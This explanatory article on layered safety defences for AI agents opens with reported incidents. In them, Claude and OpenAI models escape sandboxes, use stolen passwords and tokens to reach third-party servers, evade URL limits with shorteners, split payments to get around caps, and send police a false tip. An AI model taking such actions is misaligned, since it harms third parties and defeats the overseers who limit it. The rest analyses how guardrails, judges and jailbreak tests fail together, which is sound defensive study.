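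Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally broke its target, which made the task impossible. It tried to leave the exercise eight times, but the environment provided no way to do so. It then looked for other ways to finish, found an outside organisation's machine, and used a password stored there to gain administrator access. The model was right to try to stop, but the later attack was still a failure of judgement. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

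Most of Anthropic's immediate changes were outside the model. A new classifier blocks a tool call when the agent appears to be probing or escaping its environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside evaluators to cut off internet access by default, test the sandbox before each evaluation and confirm that every task has a solution. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false. In training, Anthropic tightened its checks for environments that reward cheating.

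During an evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox that was working as intended, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). OpenAI's system card for Astra describes alignment improvements at several stages of training, from the choice of data to the way OpenAI grades behaviour. Improving the sandbox alone may not be enough. OpenAI reports that, in testing, Astra built an attack on a web browser that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The company now says its safeguards have to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as malicious users.

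Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious cases. Most involved an agent that couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle. In one evaluation, Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw on the university's server and used it to run the calculations there. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* also reports that Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the map's server directly.

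Anthropic has a fixed rule limiting the length of the web addresses that some of its tools will fetch, partly to block injection attacks. Several models, including Claude Opus 5, got around the limit by using free services that shorten long addresses. The rule may have worked as written, but it checked the length of an address and not where it led. The company could block known shortening services or check the final destination, but neither change would make a model less inclined to look for another workaround.

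In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, its instructions barred it from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly bar it from submitting forms. Training is supposed to help in situations the instructions don't cover, but it didn't here. A rule against submitting forms on live websites would have prevented the tip. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and according to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic did not discover it until more than two months later.

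Anthropic responded by extending its cutoff of live internet access to cover all internal evaluations. That should prevent most incidents of this kind during testing, whatever the model outputs. A company that sells a web research agent can't do the same, because its customers need the agent to visit live websites and sometimes submit forms on them.

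## How security engineering judges layered defences

Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence in its July incidents. Engineers usually address this weakness through defence in depth, which uses several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. For an agent, the layers could be safety training, fixed rules and a learned judge. How much harm they prevent together depends on how good each layer is and how often they miss the same things.

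### When miss rates multiply

Suppose a rule layer and a learned judge each miss 10% of harmful proposals. If their misses are statistically independent, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other, 10% × 10% = 1% of harmful proposals get past both. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the calculation to ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same cases.

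Most real layers fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the miss rates of two layers, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the layers are independent and positive if they tend to miss the same proposals. The joint miss rate is then exactly

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

This formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two layers that sometimes miss and sometimes don't. For two layers that each miss 10%, the probability that both miss is 1% + ρ × 9%.

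| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | about 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 10% |

If the two layers' misses have a correlation of 0.4, adding the second layer cuts the miss rate to about half, rather than to the tenth it would reach if the misses were independent.

A slight correlation between the layers' misses matters more when each layer rarely misses. Two independent layers that each miss 0.1% of harmful proposals would together let through one in a million harmful proposals. If their misses had a correlation of 0.1, they would let through about 100 in a million.

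A low correlation can also hide a complete overlap. Suppose the rules miss 10% of harmful proposals, the judge misses 1%, and the rules miss everything that the judge misses. The rules then add nothing to the judge, but the correlation is only about 0.3. A company is therefore safer looking at the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful proposals that both layers miss.

Layers with different weaknesses catch more harm, but they may also block more harmless work. If two layers each block 5% of harmless actions, together they block 5% when they make the same mistakes and 10% when their mistakes never overlap. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) counts false alarms among the drawbacks of adding another detector to a computer network.

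### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s because they wanted to rely on it in aircraft and nuclear reactors. Several teams would write the same program separately, and the system would run all the versions at once and use the majority's answer. If the versions failed independently, the majority would rarely be wrong.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities separately write programs to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

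The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. At these rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases if their failures had been independent. They actually did so in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Part of the reason was that people working separately made the same mistakes. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities. This made one program fail in 231 cases and another in 37, and the first program also failed in all 37. A shared mistake doesn't always cause many shared failures, though. Four programmers wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but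 this made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

The experiment covered one problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson accepted that the result might not hold for other programs. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it.

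*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that, in the experiment, groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. Some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

Coding agents seem to have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes two recent experiments, neither yet peer-reviewed. In one, researchers had agents running on 23 models write 48 versions of the anti-missile program, and many versions failed together. Majority votes among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, majority votes among five models achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have produced. A company that adds a second language model as a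 check should therefore expect the second model to share some of the first one's blind spots.

### Why separate work doesn't produce independent failures

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained mathematically why programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. This can happen because some inputs tend to be hard for everyone.

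Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input *x*. Suppose there are three kinds of input:

| Kind of input | Share of inputs | Chance that a program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 48% |
| Moderate | 20% | 2% |
| Easy | 60% | 0% |

On average, a program fails on 0.2 × 48% + 0.2 × 2% = 10% of inputs. Now take two programs, written with no contact between the authors. On a hard input, both fail with probability 0.48 × 0.48, or about 23%. On a moderate input, the probability is only 0.04%. Over all inputs, both fail in

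0.2 × 23.04% + 0.2 × 0.04% ≈ 4.6%

of cases. This is the same as the result for a correlation of 0.4, although neither programmer influenced the other. If one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is likely to fail too.

In general, the chance that both programs fail is

(mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the result under independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. Eckhardt and Lee therefore proved that the programs fail independently only if all inputs that can occur are equally hard.

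Their assumptions are generous, because in practice programmers also share textbooks, tools and ambiguous instructions. Hiring a separate team or buying from another vendor does not remove the correlation. Ghanem makes this point about AI systems, since two completely separate companies may use the same model, or different models trained on much of the same public text.

### Methods with different weak spots

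In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this theory to versions made by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. Suppose method A has the failure rates from the example above, while method B does badly where A does well:

| Kind of input | Share | A fails | B fails | Two A versions both fail | An A and a B version both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
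| Kind 1 | 20% | 48% | 2% | 23% | 0.96% |
| Kind 2 | 20% | 2% | 48% | 0.04% | 0.96% |
| Other | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 10% | 4.6% | 0.38% |

Each version fails on 10% of inputs, but an A and a B version fail together on only 0.38%. That is better than the 1% expected under independence. In general, the chance that both fail is

(mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

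The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, so layers can do better than independence.

A less reliable layer can therefore be the better choice if it fails on different inputs. Suppose method B failed twice as often on every kind of input, so that its average failure rate was 20%. An A and a B version would then fail together on about 0.77% of inputs, still far less than the 4.6% for two A versions. Dung and Mai likewise recommend that AI safety researchers often give priority to techniques that fail differently from existing ones, even if those techniques are less reliable individually.

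### Rules and training as two methods

Safety training and fixed rules differ far more than two programs written by students. For a situation *x*, let *q*(*x*) be the chance that the model proposes something harmful and *m*(*x*) the chance that the rules let it through. Using the same mathematics as Ghanem's model of a program's builder and its tester, the harm rate is

(mean of *q*) × (mean of *m*) + covariance of *q* and *m*.

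Here the mean of *m* is the rules' average miss rate over all situations, whereas the *m* in the earlier formula includes the effect of the covariance. A company that multiplies its model's *q* by an *m* measured on a general test collection leaves the covariance out.

Ghanem proposes a ratio that would reveal this error. For rules, the ratio is the miss rate on the model's own harmful proposals divided by the miss rate on harmful proposals from another source. If the rules miss 15% of the model's harmful proposals and 5% of the others, the ratio is 3, and multiplying the separate rates would underestimate the harm by a factor of three.

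Rules and training probably have different weak spots. A model may lose track of how much it has paid someone today, while a few lines of code can keep an exact total. That code can't recognise a misleading summary, but a well-trained model may decline to write one. Ghanem argues that fixed checks don't share the blind spots of learned models, and that their weakness is that they catch only the kinds of fault someone wrote them to catch. He bases this on how the checks work and does not measure it.

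Some cases, such as the forged 400-dollar invoice, are difficult for both layers. An error in the written policy can also affect both. If the policy omits a limit on where refunds may go, the engineers won't write a rule for it and the developers won't train the model to respect it.

The people and models that write the rules can bring back the correlated failures that Eckhardt and Lee described. Yu and colleagues' system missed two clauses of the retail policy, and their hand-written checker at first missed the same two. If the same language model runs the agent and drafts its rules, it may misread a clause the same way in both roles.

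Testing can also make the layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also reduce the differences between versions. The same could happen to an agent if a company uses the same attacks to improve both the agent's safety training and its rules. Both layers would get better at stopping those attacks but could still miss the same new ones.

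Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing each layer for its strength against the threats most likely to get past the others, an approach they call tailored diversity. Suppose a company's model proposes something harmful in 2% of payment tasks and 2% of email tasks, and the rules miss 1% of the harmful payments and 80% of the harmful emails. Training that halves both rates of harmful proposals would prevent one harmful payment per 10,000 payment tasks and 80 harmful emails per 10,000 email tasks. The company could therefore accept a model that proposes harmful payments more often, with little added harm, but not one that proposes harmful emails more often.

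### Attackers choose the cases

These calculations assume that each kind of case occurs at a fixed frequency, but an attacker can choose which cases to send. In the table above, two A versions fail together on 4.6% of inputs. An attacker who knows their weak spot sends only inputs of kind 1, and then both fail 23% of the time. With an A and a B version, no kind of input makes both fail more than 0.96% of the time. Combining different methods is therefore even more valuable against an attacker than against accidents.

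An attacker can also search within one kind of attack for a particular case that gets past every layer, and then reuse it. The average miss rate on a fixed collection of attacks is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed after that.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities are useful even against deliberate attacks, because the defender is uncertain about what attackers know and when they will succeed. Some security experts conclude that they are useless there. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish the time until the first successful intrusion from what follows, since attackers may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until the defender fixes it.

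They also recommend measuring each layer separately for each category of attack. Within a category, the joint miss rate can't be higher than the lower of the two layers' miss rates, however their failures are related. In the example with methods A and B, the lower rate is 2% for both kinds of difficult input, so the joint miss rate can't exceed 2% for either kind. This limit is an average within a category, so a broad category can still include specific attacks that both layers miss more often.

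The benefit of an extra layer also depends on how much work it adds for the attacker. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a service that runs on several servers, any one of which can keep it going. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, more servers mean more work. If all the servers have the same hidden flaw, an attacker who has used it against one can attack the rest with almost no extra effort. And if one compromised server can corrupt the others, adding servers gives the attacker more ways in.

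To succeed against an agent with rules, a prompt injection has to manipulate the model's output and also lead to an action that the rules allow. Manipulating the output does not help an attacker get past a rule such as a payment cap. If the second layer is instead a learned judge based on the same model, a single text may be enough to defeat both layers.

Even without an outside attacker, a guardrail's average miss rate can understate the risk, because a persistent agent may try other routes after it is blocked.

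### Swiss cheese and shared causes

The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared protections to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in a slice are the conditions in which that protection fails, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

Critics object that the Swiss cheese model doesn't define the holes or explain why they line up. It can make an accident look like several unrelated pieces of bad luck, when a single cause may have opened a hole in every slice. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three copies of a system built in triplicate for safety.

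In Anthropic's July incidents, the misconfigured internet connection also weakened two defences at once. It removed the network limit and made the models' instructions false, so the models were more likely to misjudge what their actions could affect. Multiplying the two defences' separate failure rates would have underestimated the risk.

Dung and Mai looked for such shared causes among techniques for aligning AI models. They compared seven techniques with seven failure modes, conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing. Three of the techniques are relatively cheap and fit the way companies already train models: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. According to their analysis, all three could fail in the same five conditions:

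- AI capabilities become extremely high or increase very suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model applies its alignment training in unexpected and dangerous ways in new situations.

The techniques with the fewest failure modes are expensive or reduce what the AI can do. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals. Dung and Mai also see promise in combining two techniques with different weaknesses, AI debate and representation engineering. In debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, which could expose a model that pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents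 concepts such as honesty. It avoids several of debate's weaknesses, but both techniques depend on the model behaving as intended in new situations.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on reasoning without measurements. Two techniques that could both fail under some condition won't necessarily fail in the same cases, so the number of shared failure modes can't be converted into a value of ρ. But if the analysis is roughly right, a company gains less from adding another common form of training than the multiplication argument implies.

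Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other controls outside the model, though they consider such controls promising because they work so differently. The payment cap would hold in several of the five conditions. It stops an excessive payment even if the model is only pretending to be aligned or has picked up bad behaviour from narrow training, and checking the total takes one addition. Rising capability is a greater threat because the model may find a way around the check, much as Astra escaped a browser's sandbox in testing. The cap also doesn't prevent harm in situations its author did not foresee.

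### What a safety case has to show

According to Dung and Mai, Google DeepMind cites defence in depth in its 2025 account of how it protects against misuse, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. Dung and Mai also quote the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. This conclusion is a good reason to use several methods, but it doesn't show how much protection they provide together.

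In other industries, a company may have to answer that question in a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. If the argument relies on several layers, it needs evidence about whether they fail together. Littlewood and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence for software versions, which could apply to an agent as follows:

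| Kind of evidence | What a company could show for an agent |
|---|---|
| How people made the layers | Different people wrote the rules and trained the model, using different test cases |
| How the layers differ | The rules are fixed code, and the model's judgement comes from its trained weights |
| How the layers fail | On the same harmful cases, few get past both |

Only the last kind measures joint failure directly. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and wrote different programs, but those programs still failed together.

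The 1992 civil aviation guidelines that Littlewood and colleagues cite don't require different versions of the same software. A manufacturer may use different versions in place of some standard safety checks, but it must then demonstrate the specific benefit it claims. Airbus used different versions in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, although the aircraft's certification did not depend on them.

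Boeing decided against having separate teams write different versions of the software for its 777, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software engineers and system engineers that helps to catch errors in the requirements. An AI company faces the same trade-off when deciding whether the people who write the rules should talk to the people who train the model. If they never talk, they are less likely to copy each other's mistakes but also less likely to notice that the policy itself is wrong.

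Demonstrating a very low failure rate directly takes many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and about 46,000 for once in 10,000. The original requirement for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in an emergency was once in 10,000, but British nuclear regulators accepted once in 1,000.

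Assuming independence would greatly reduce the testing needed to support such claims. Engineers could test two systems 4,600 times each, multiply the two failure rates and claim one failure in a million. By the same calculation, showing that directly would take about 4.6 million tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates. Testing for independence would require observing enough joint failures, which are too rare to observe.

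A company can avoid this problem when code enforces a policy exactly, as with the payment cap, because the safety case can rest on the code and on evidence that every payment passes through it. For harms that the rules catch only sometimes, the company has to run both layers on the same cases and record which ones each layer misses.

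## Measurements of whether layers fail together

Yang (2026) ran a rule layer and four learned judges on the same agent actions and found that the rules and a judge rarely missed the same actions. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards around chat models and found that most failed on largely the same requests.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

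Yang ran his 174 text-matching rules and the judges on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a check should block. The judges are general language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Every layer can also return "review", which refers the decision to a person.

The rules missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions (13.4%). Haiku and Opus each missed 59 (10.5%).

| Pair | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
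|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 7.9 actions | 7 actions (1.3%) |
| Haiku and Opus | 6.2 actions | 29 actions (5.2%) |

Multiplying the miss rates of the rules and Opus closely predicts how often both miss. For the two judges, the same calculation underestimates joint misses by a factor of nearly five.

Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent independent layers. If *n* independent layers each miss a share *g* of harmful actions, all of them miss *g*ⁿ. Solving for *n* gives

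*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, or √(*p*₁*p*₂) for two layers. For the rules and Opus, *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, so

*n* = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) ≈ 2.06.

For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 0.105, so

*n* = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.32.

The second judge therefore adds about a third as much as an independent layer would. The value of 2.06 is based on only seven joint misses, and its 95% interval runs from 1.72 to 2.48, so the small excess over 2 is within sampling error.

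The other pairs follow the same pattern. The rules paired with a judge amount to 1.80 to 2.13 layers, and two judges amount to 1.21 to 1.57. Using a judge from another company helps little. Yang also tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of his three collections, and pairing it with each of the other judges gave 1.31 to 1.43 layers.

### How to count a referral

In these figures, a "review" verdict counts as a catch because the action does not run automatically. Yang also repeated every calculation with "review" as a miss, because nobody may be there to review the action. The choice matters most for GPT-5.5, which gave a "review" verdict on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those verdicts count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses.

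Suppose a company already uses the three Claude judges and wants to add one more layer.

| Dangerous actions that get past every layer | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude judges | 26 | 32 |
| With GPT-5.5 added | 5 | 19 |
| With the rules added | 4 | 4 |

GPT-5.5 looks about as useful as the rules when referrals count as catches, and much less useful when they don't. Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on this choice, and each time GPT-5.5 looked better when referrals counted. Counting referrals as catches is right for a company whose staff review every referral and decide correctly, but not for a company without reviewers.

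A layer's accuracy when tested alone also does not reliably predict how much it adds to other layers. The extra cloud rules cut Yang's misses on unfamiliar commands from 52.9% to 33.3%, but they stopped no command that any three judges had all missed, because the judges already caught the commands those rules stopped. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions when used alone, but it caught two or three that three judges had all missed.

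### Limits of the result

Yang did not establish that rules and judges fail independently. His standard, set before he collected most of the judges' verdicts again, was that the odds of the rules missing an action should change by less than a factor of two when the judge also misses it. No pairing of the rules with a judge met this standard under both ways of counting referrals. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval for that factor runs from 0.31 to 10, so the data are compatible with a strong overlap in what they miss.

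Independence also helps little if a layer is inaccurate. On the collection of unfamiliar commands, the rules missed 52.9%, so adding them to an independent judge would only cut the judge's misses roughly in half. The number of equivalent layers may not show this because it adjusts for each layer's accuracy.

It can even look good when two layers overlap completely. Suppose the rules miss 53% of dangerous actions, a judge misses 5%, and the rules miss everything the judge misses. The rules then add nothing, but *g* is √(0.53 × 0.05) ≈ 0.163 and

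*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.163) ≈ 1.65.

Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value next to each result. Over all 560 dangerous actions, complete overlap would give most pairs of rules and a judge a value close to 1, so values near 2 are informative. On the unfamiliar actions, complete overlap would give values between 1.54 and 1.73, and the measured values were 1.75 to 2.05. That collection has only 87 dangerous actions, so the difference is too small to prove much.

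The rules and all three collections come from Yang's own project, and one of the collections was used to tune the rules. The result was weaker when he ran the layers on 558 risky shell scripts from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark by another team. The rules missed 77% of the scripts and the judges missed 60% to 73%. The overlap between the rules' misses and a judge's was about midway between independence and complete overlap, apparently largely because some scripts were hard for every layer.

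A judge's miss rate can change without warning. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 but received answers from the older Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches, and usually the only sign was the model name recorded with each call. He later repeated the test with fixed versions. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless ones, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95 and raised 4 false alarms. The contrast between the two kinds of pair stayed the same.

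Nobody attacked the layers in any of these tests, and Yang warns that a company can't treat a value near 2 as protection against an attacker who adapts to its defences.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed did test attackers who know the defences. They protected two small open chat models from 2023, Vicuna 7B and the more strongly aligned Llama 2 7B, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests by rewording them automatically. The seven safeguards were:

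- a guard model that classifies requests and replies
- two probes that look for signs of a harmful request in the chat model's internal activity
- a filter for text that the chat model finds improbable
- a fixed statistic that flags odd-looking text
- an added instruction that encourages refusal
- a procedure that runs several slightly altered copies of the request and follows the majority of the replies

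Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things a tester could measure when an attacker wants help with, for example, a fraudulent email. The first is whether the attacker can get the request past each of two safeguards, using a different wording for each. The second is whether a single wording gets past both. The third is whether an attacker working against the whole stack succeeds. The formula for joint misses applies only when both safeguards receive the same wording, but a company's risk depends on attacks against the whole stack.

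Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment on Vicuna gives no reason to think that any two safeguards share a special weakness. The correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs with the guard model, which blocked almost everything. When the same attack was run repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguards, the successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.620. The highest pair exceeded this baseline by only 0.026, while the three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094.

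Most of the correlation arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against unprotected Vicuna lowered the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. By a second method, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. The share varies, however: it was 34% for Llama 2 by the first method, and Yang's estimates for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62% depending on how he measured difficulty.

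Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave every safeguard the same 800 attack texts. The filter for improbable text and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1, because neither blocked anything. Four of the seven safeguards left Vicuna's reply unchanged for at least 770 of the texts. A tester who computed correlations without running the unprotected model could mistake this inactivity for a shared blind spot.

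Excluding the guard model, the best single safeguard let 64.7% of the attacks on Vicuna succeed. 47.3% of the requests beat each of the six remaining safeguards when tested separately, so that was the predicted success rate against all six together. When the researchers attacked the combined safeguards, 57.3% of the attacks succeeded, which is less than half of the expected improvement over the best single safeguard.

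Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this gap to interactions between the safeguards, but luck in the attacks could explain much of it. Each attack on unprotected Vicuna succeeds on about 74% of requests, and two runs have a correlation of 0.62. Both runs therefore succeed on about

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

of requests. Predicting the success of one attack from the overlap of two would thus come out 7 points too low even with no safeguards, and the gaps for assembled pairs of safeguards were 7 to 9 points. The measured 57.3% is still the better guide to the risk.

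The evidence that safeguards interact is stronger for harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The combined stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own.

### A weaker model behind stronger safeguards

The two chat models are the same size but differ in alignment, so the experiment is also a rough test of whether outside layers can make up for weaker training.

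| | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, no safeguards | 74% | 15% |
| Attacks that succeed, six safeguards without the guard model | 57% | 6% |
| Attacks that succeed, all seven safeguards | 2% | 0% |
| Harmless requests refused, no safeguards | 8% | 50% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven safeguards | 83% | 100% |

With six safeguards, Vicuna was still far less safe than unprotected Llama 2, but adding the guard model made it the safer of the two. The guard model alone reduced successful attacks on Vicuna to 3%, and Vicuna then refused 26% of the harmless requests, about half as many as unprotected Llama 2. These harmless requests resemble the harmful ones, so refusals would be rarer in ordinary use.

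Outside protection did make up for weaker alignment here, but the guard model was itself trained to recognise harm, so the result is weak evidence about fixed rules. The result also depends on the attack. A second method, in which a language model rewrote the requests, got past the guard model in 19% of cases with about a thirtieth as many attempts.

### Why the two studies differ

Yang's rules don't consult a model. Of the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, however, five read or influence the chat model they protect, and a sixth is a language model. The seventh, the fixed statistic, is most like a rule, but it blocked none of the attacks aimed at it, so its results can't show how a working rule would behave.

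The two studies also define failure differently. Yang recorded only each layer's verdict. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a failure only if the chat model gave a harmful answer, so a refusal by the model counted as a success for every safeguard. These shared successes make the safeguards' results similar even if the safeguards have nothing in common.

Finally, Yang used a fixed collection, while the attackers kept changing their wording until it worked. Wording can decide the result. The filter for improbable text blocked every attack that added a string of nonsense to the request but none that used fluent sentences.

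The studies are therefore compatible. A rule layer can fail nearly independently of a judge on ordinary cases, and an attacker may still find cases that both miss. Their apparent agreement on how strongly learned safeguards correlate is less solid, because Yang compares his judges with correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 from an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that an earlier version had a flaw that could make safeguards look alike when they weren't.

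### The missing measurement

To decide how far rules can replace safety training, a company needs to know whether its rules miss the actions that a poorly aligned agent proposes. Yang's collections provide only indirect evidence, because no agent proposed the actions in them. The rules stopped 52 of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus let through as a judge. If an agent proposes harmful actions mainly because it fails to recognise the danger, rules may therefore catch most of them. This result doesn't show whether rules would stop an agent that recognises the danger and looks for a way around them.

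*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* describes one such workaround. The test set a limit of 1,000 dollars per transfer and explicitly banned splitting payments. When asked to move 2,000 dollars, an agent made two transfers of 1,000 dollars. A rule that checks each transfer against the limit would allow both.

In one group of scenarios, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers 82% of the time when the software blocked them, and completed them 41% of the time when it didn't. The two figures come from separate conditions, and the second had no block in place, so together they don't show a miss rate of one half.

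The closest attempt at the missing measurement uses a learned guard. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent that operates a desktop computer on 45 ordinary tasks in which the easiest route causes damage. For example, when asked to clear the YouTube history, the agent may also delete the rest of the browsing history. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 17 of the tasks unsafely without a guard and 15 with a guard based on Gemini 3 Pro.

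The same guard had done much better on a prepared collection of actions. It correctly classified every action from ordinary runs and 84% of those from a model told to suggest subtly unsafe steps, but only 50% of those from the agent's own runs on the risky tasks. Its published scores imply that it missed about 31% of unsafe actions in the whole collection, while it failed to prevent 15 of 17 unsafe runs, or 88%. Ghanem's ratio between the two miss rates would be nearly three. This figure is rough because one rate counts actions and the other counts runs, but it is worrying that the guard did worst on the mistakes an agent actually made.

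Fixed rules might have done better or worse. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan detected the damage with ordinary code that compared files, permissions and settings. A rule layer could run similar checks in advance, but someone would first have to know which files and settings to protect.

Several studies run fixed rules on live agents, but like Hong and colleagues, they use the same rules to define violations, so they can't detect violations the rules miss. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which covers six models, has the same limitation. It also found that the models attempted forbidden calls equally often whether or not the rules were in force. Sankar and colleagues took runs without a guardrail, replayed them against the rules, and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had gone through, but this method also finds only violations the rules cover.

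Part of the necessary data already exists. *AgentGuard* (2026) draws on 642 documented failures by real coding agents, with the commands they ran and the resulting changes to the project, to write 15 sets of instructions that the agent loads before it acts. A researcher could instead run a fixed set of rules over these records and count the failures the rules miss. The records would also have to show which failures came from better-aligned models and which from worse-aligned ones.

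A direct comparison needs harmful proposals from both kinds of model, and someone other than the rules' authors to judge what is harmful. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 10% from one of 30%, a tester needs about 62 harmful proposals from each model. Collecting them would take about 620 tasks if a model proposes harm in 10% of tasks, and about 62,000 if it does so in 0.1%.
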